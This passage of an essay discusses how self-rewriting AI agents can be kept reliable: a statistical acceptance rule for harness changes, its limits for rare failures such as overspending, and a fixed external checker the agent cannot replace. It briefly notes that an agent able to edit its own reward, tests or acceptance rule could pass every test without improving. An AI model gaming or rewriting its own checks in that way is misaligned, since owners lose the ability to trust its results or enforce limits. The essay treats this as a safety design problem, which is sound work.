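Most agents that rewrite themselves rely on tests instead of proofs. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of self-rewriting code but evaluates new versions on benchmarks. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out what such tests can guarantee. In this theory, the language model stays the same while the agent changes its harness, which consists of its prompts, code, tools and the way they work together.

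Their Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it helps enough on tasks the current agent fails and alters little on tasks it already does well. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The first gate requires an estimated gain of at least τ from the failed tasks, counted as a contribution to the overall average. The second allows an average change of at most δ on the successful tasks. If Z is the estimated failure rate and the ε terms are margins of error, the change must also satisfy

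Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0.

Suppose the agent fails 30% of the time, τ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. If the margins ε_L, ε_Z and ε_D are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, then Δ = 0.08 − 0.72 × 0.06, or about 0.037. An accepted change should therefore raise the average reward by at least 0.037.

The guarantee can fail with a small probability β at each step. Cai and colleagues prove that if these probabilities add up to at most β_run over a run, then with probability at least 1 − β_run the total gain is at least the sum of the Δ values for all accepted changes. The steps need not be independent. But if β is 0.01 at every step, the sum reaches 1 after 100 steps and the theorem guarantees nothing. As with repeated rewrites of a note, a long run needs a much smaller chance of failure at each step, and here that requires more test data.

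Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only average performance. With δ at 0.05, a change could make the agent fail completely on 5% of the tasks it used to do perfectly, provided it improved enough on others. Those tasks might be the ones where the owner's limit matters. A proof about the payment tool, by contrast, covers every payment, even in rare circumstances.

Engineers could instead test directly for overspending, but detecting rare failures takes many tests. To be 95% confident that an agent overspends on fewer than one task in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. They would need new evidence after each change, since the old tests were run on a different agent.

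The theorem also assumes that the reward function and the mix of tasks stay the same, though Cai and colleagues extend it to gradual changes in the tasks by subtracting an allowance for drift. Progress under the Two-Gate rule eventually stops because the rule treats the whole permitted change on successful tasks as a possible loss. Once the agent is close to the maximum reward, no remaining gain can cover that loss. A second rule, which measures each candidate's actual losses, can allow more progress.

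Test evidence works for changes that affect how well an agent shops, where an occasional mistake is tolerable. But the reward function, the test tasks and the acceptance rule must stay fixed, because an agent that could edit any of them could pass every test without improving.

### A checker outside the agent's reach

With a fixed checker outside the agent, the induction needs only one proof about one program, the checker. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent that proof, and engineers can carry it out in a stronger formal system, as Davis and Myreen did for Milawa. Löb's theorem is no obstacle either, because the agent doesn't have to prove its own reasoning sound. The agent can freely rewrite its notes, skills and methods of finding proofs, and the checker evaluates only the results.

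For the purchasing agent, the protected part would include the payment tool, `check` and the owner's record of the limit. It would also include the compiler that builds them and the permissions that stop the agent from replacing them. *PerMIT* draws a similar boundary around its memory interface.

A fixed checker may become slow or reject useful kinds of evidence. An approach based on Milawa could let the agent improve the checker without weakening it. The agent could propose a new version of `check` with a proof that every change the new version accepts has a safety proof under the original rules. The old version would check that proof before the software installed the replacement. The agent could repeat this any number of times, because each replacement would still have to meet the original rules. It could make `check` faster, but only the owner could relax the rules, and the original soundness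 proof would not cover that decision.
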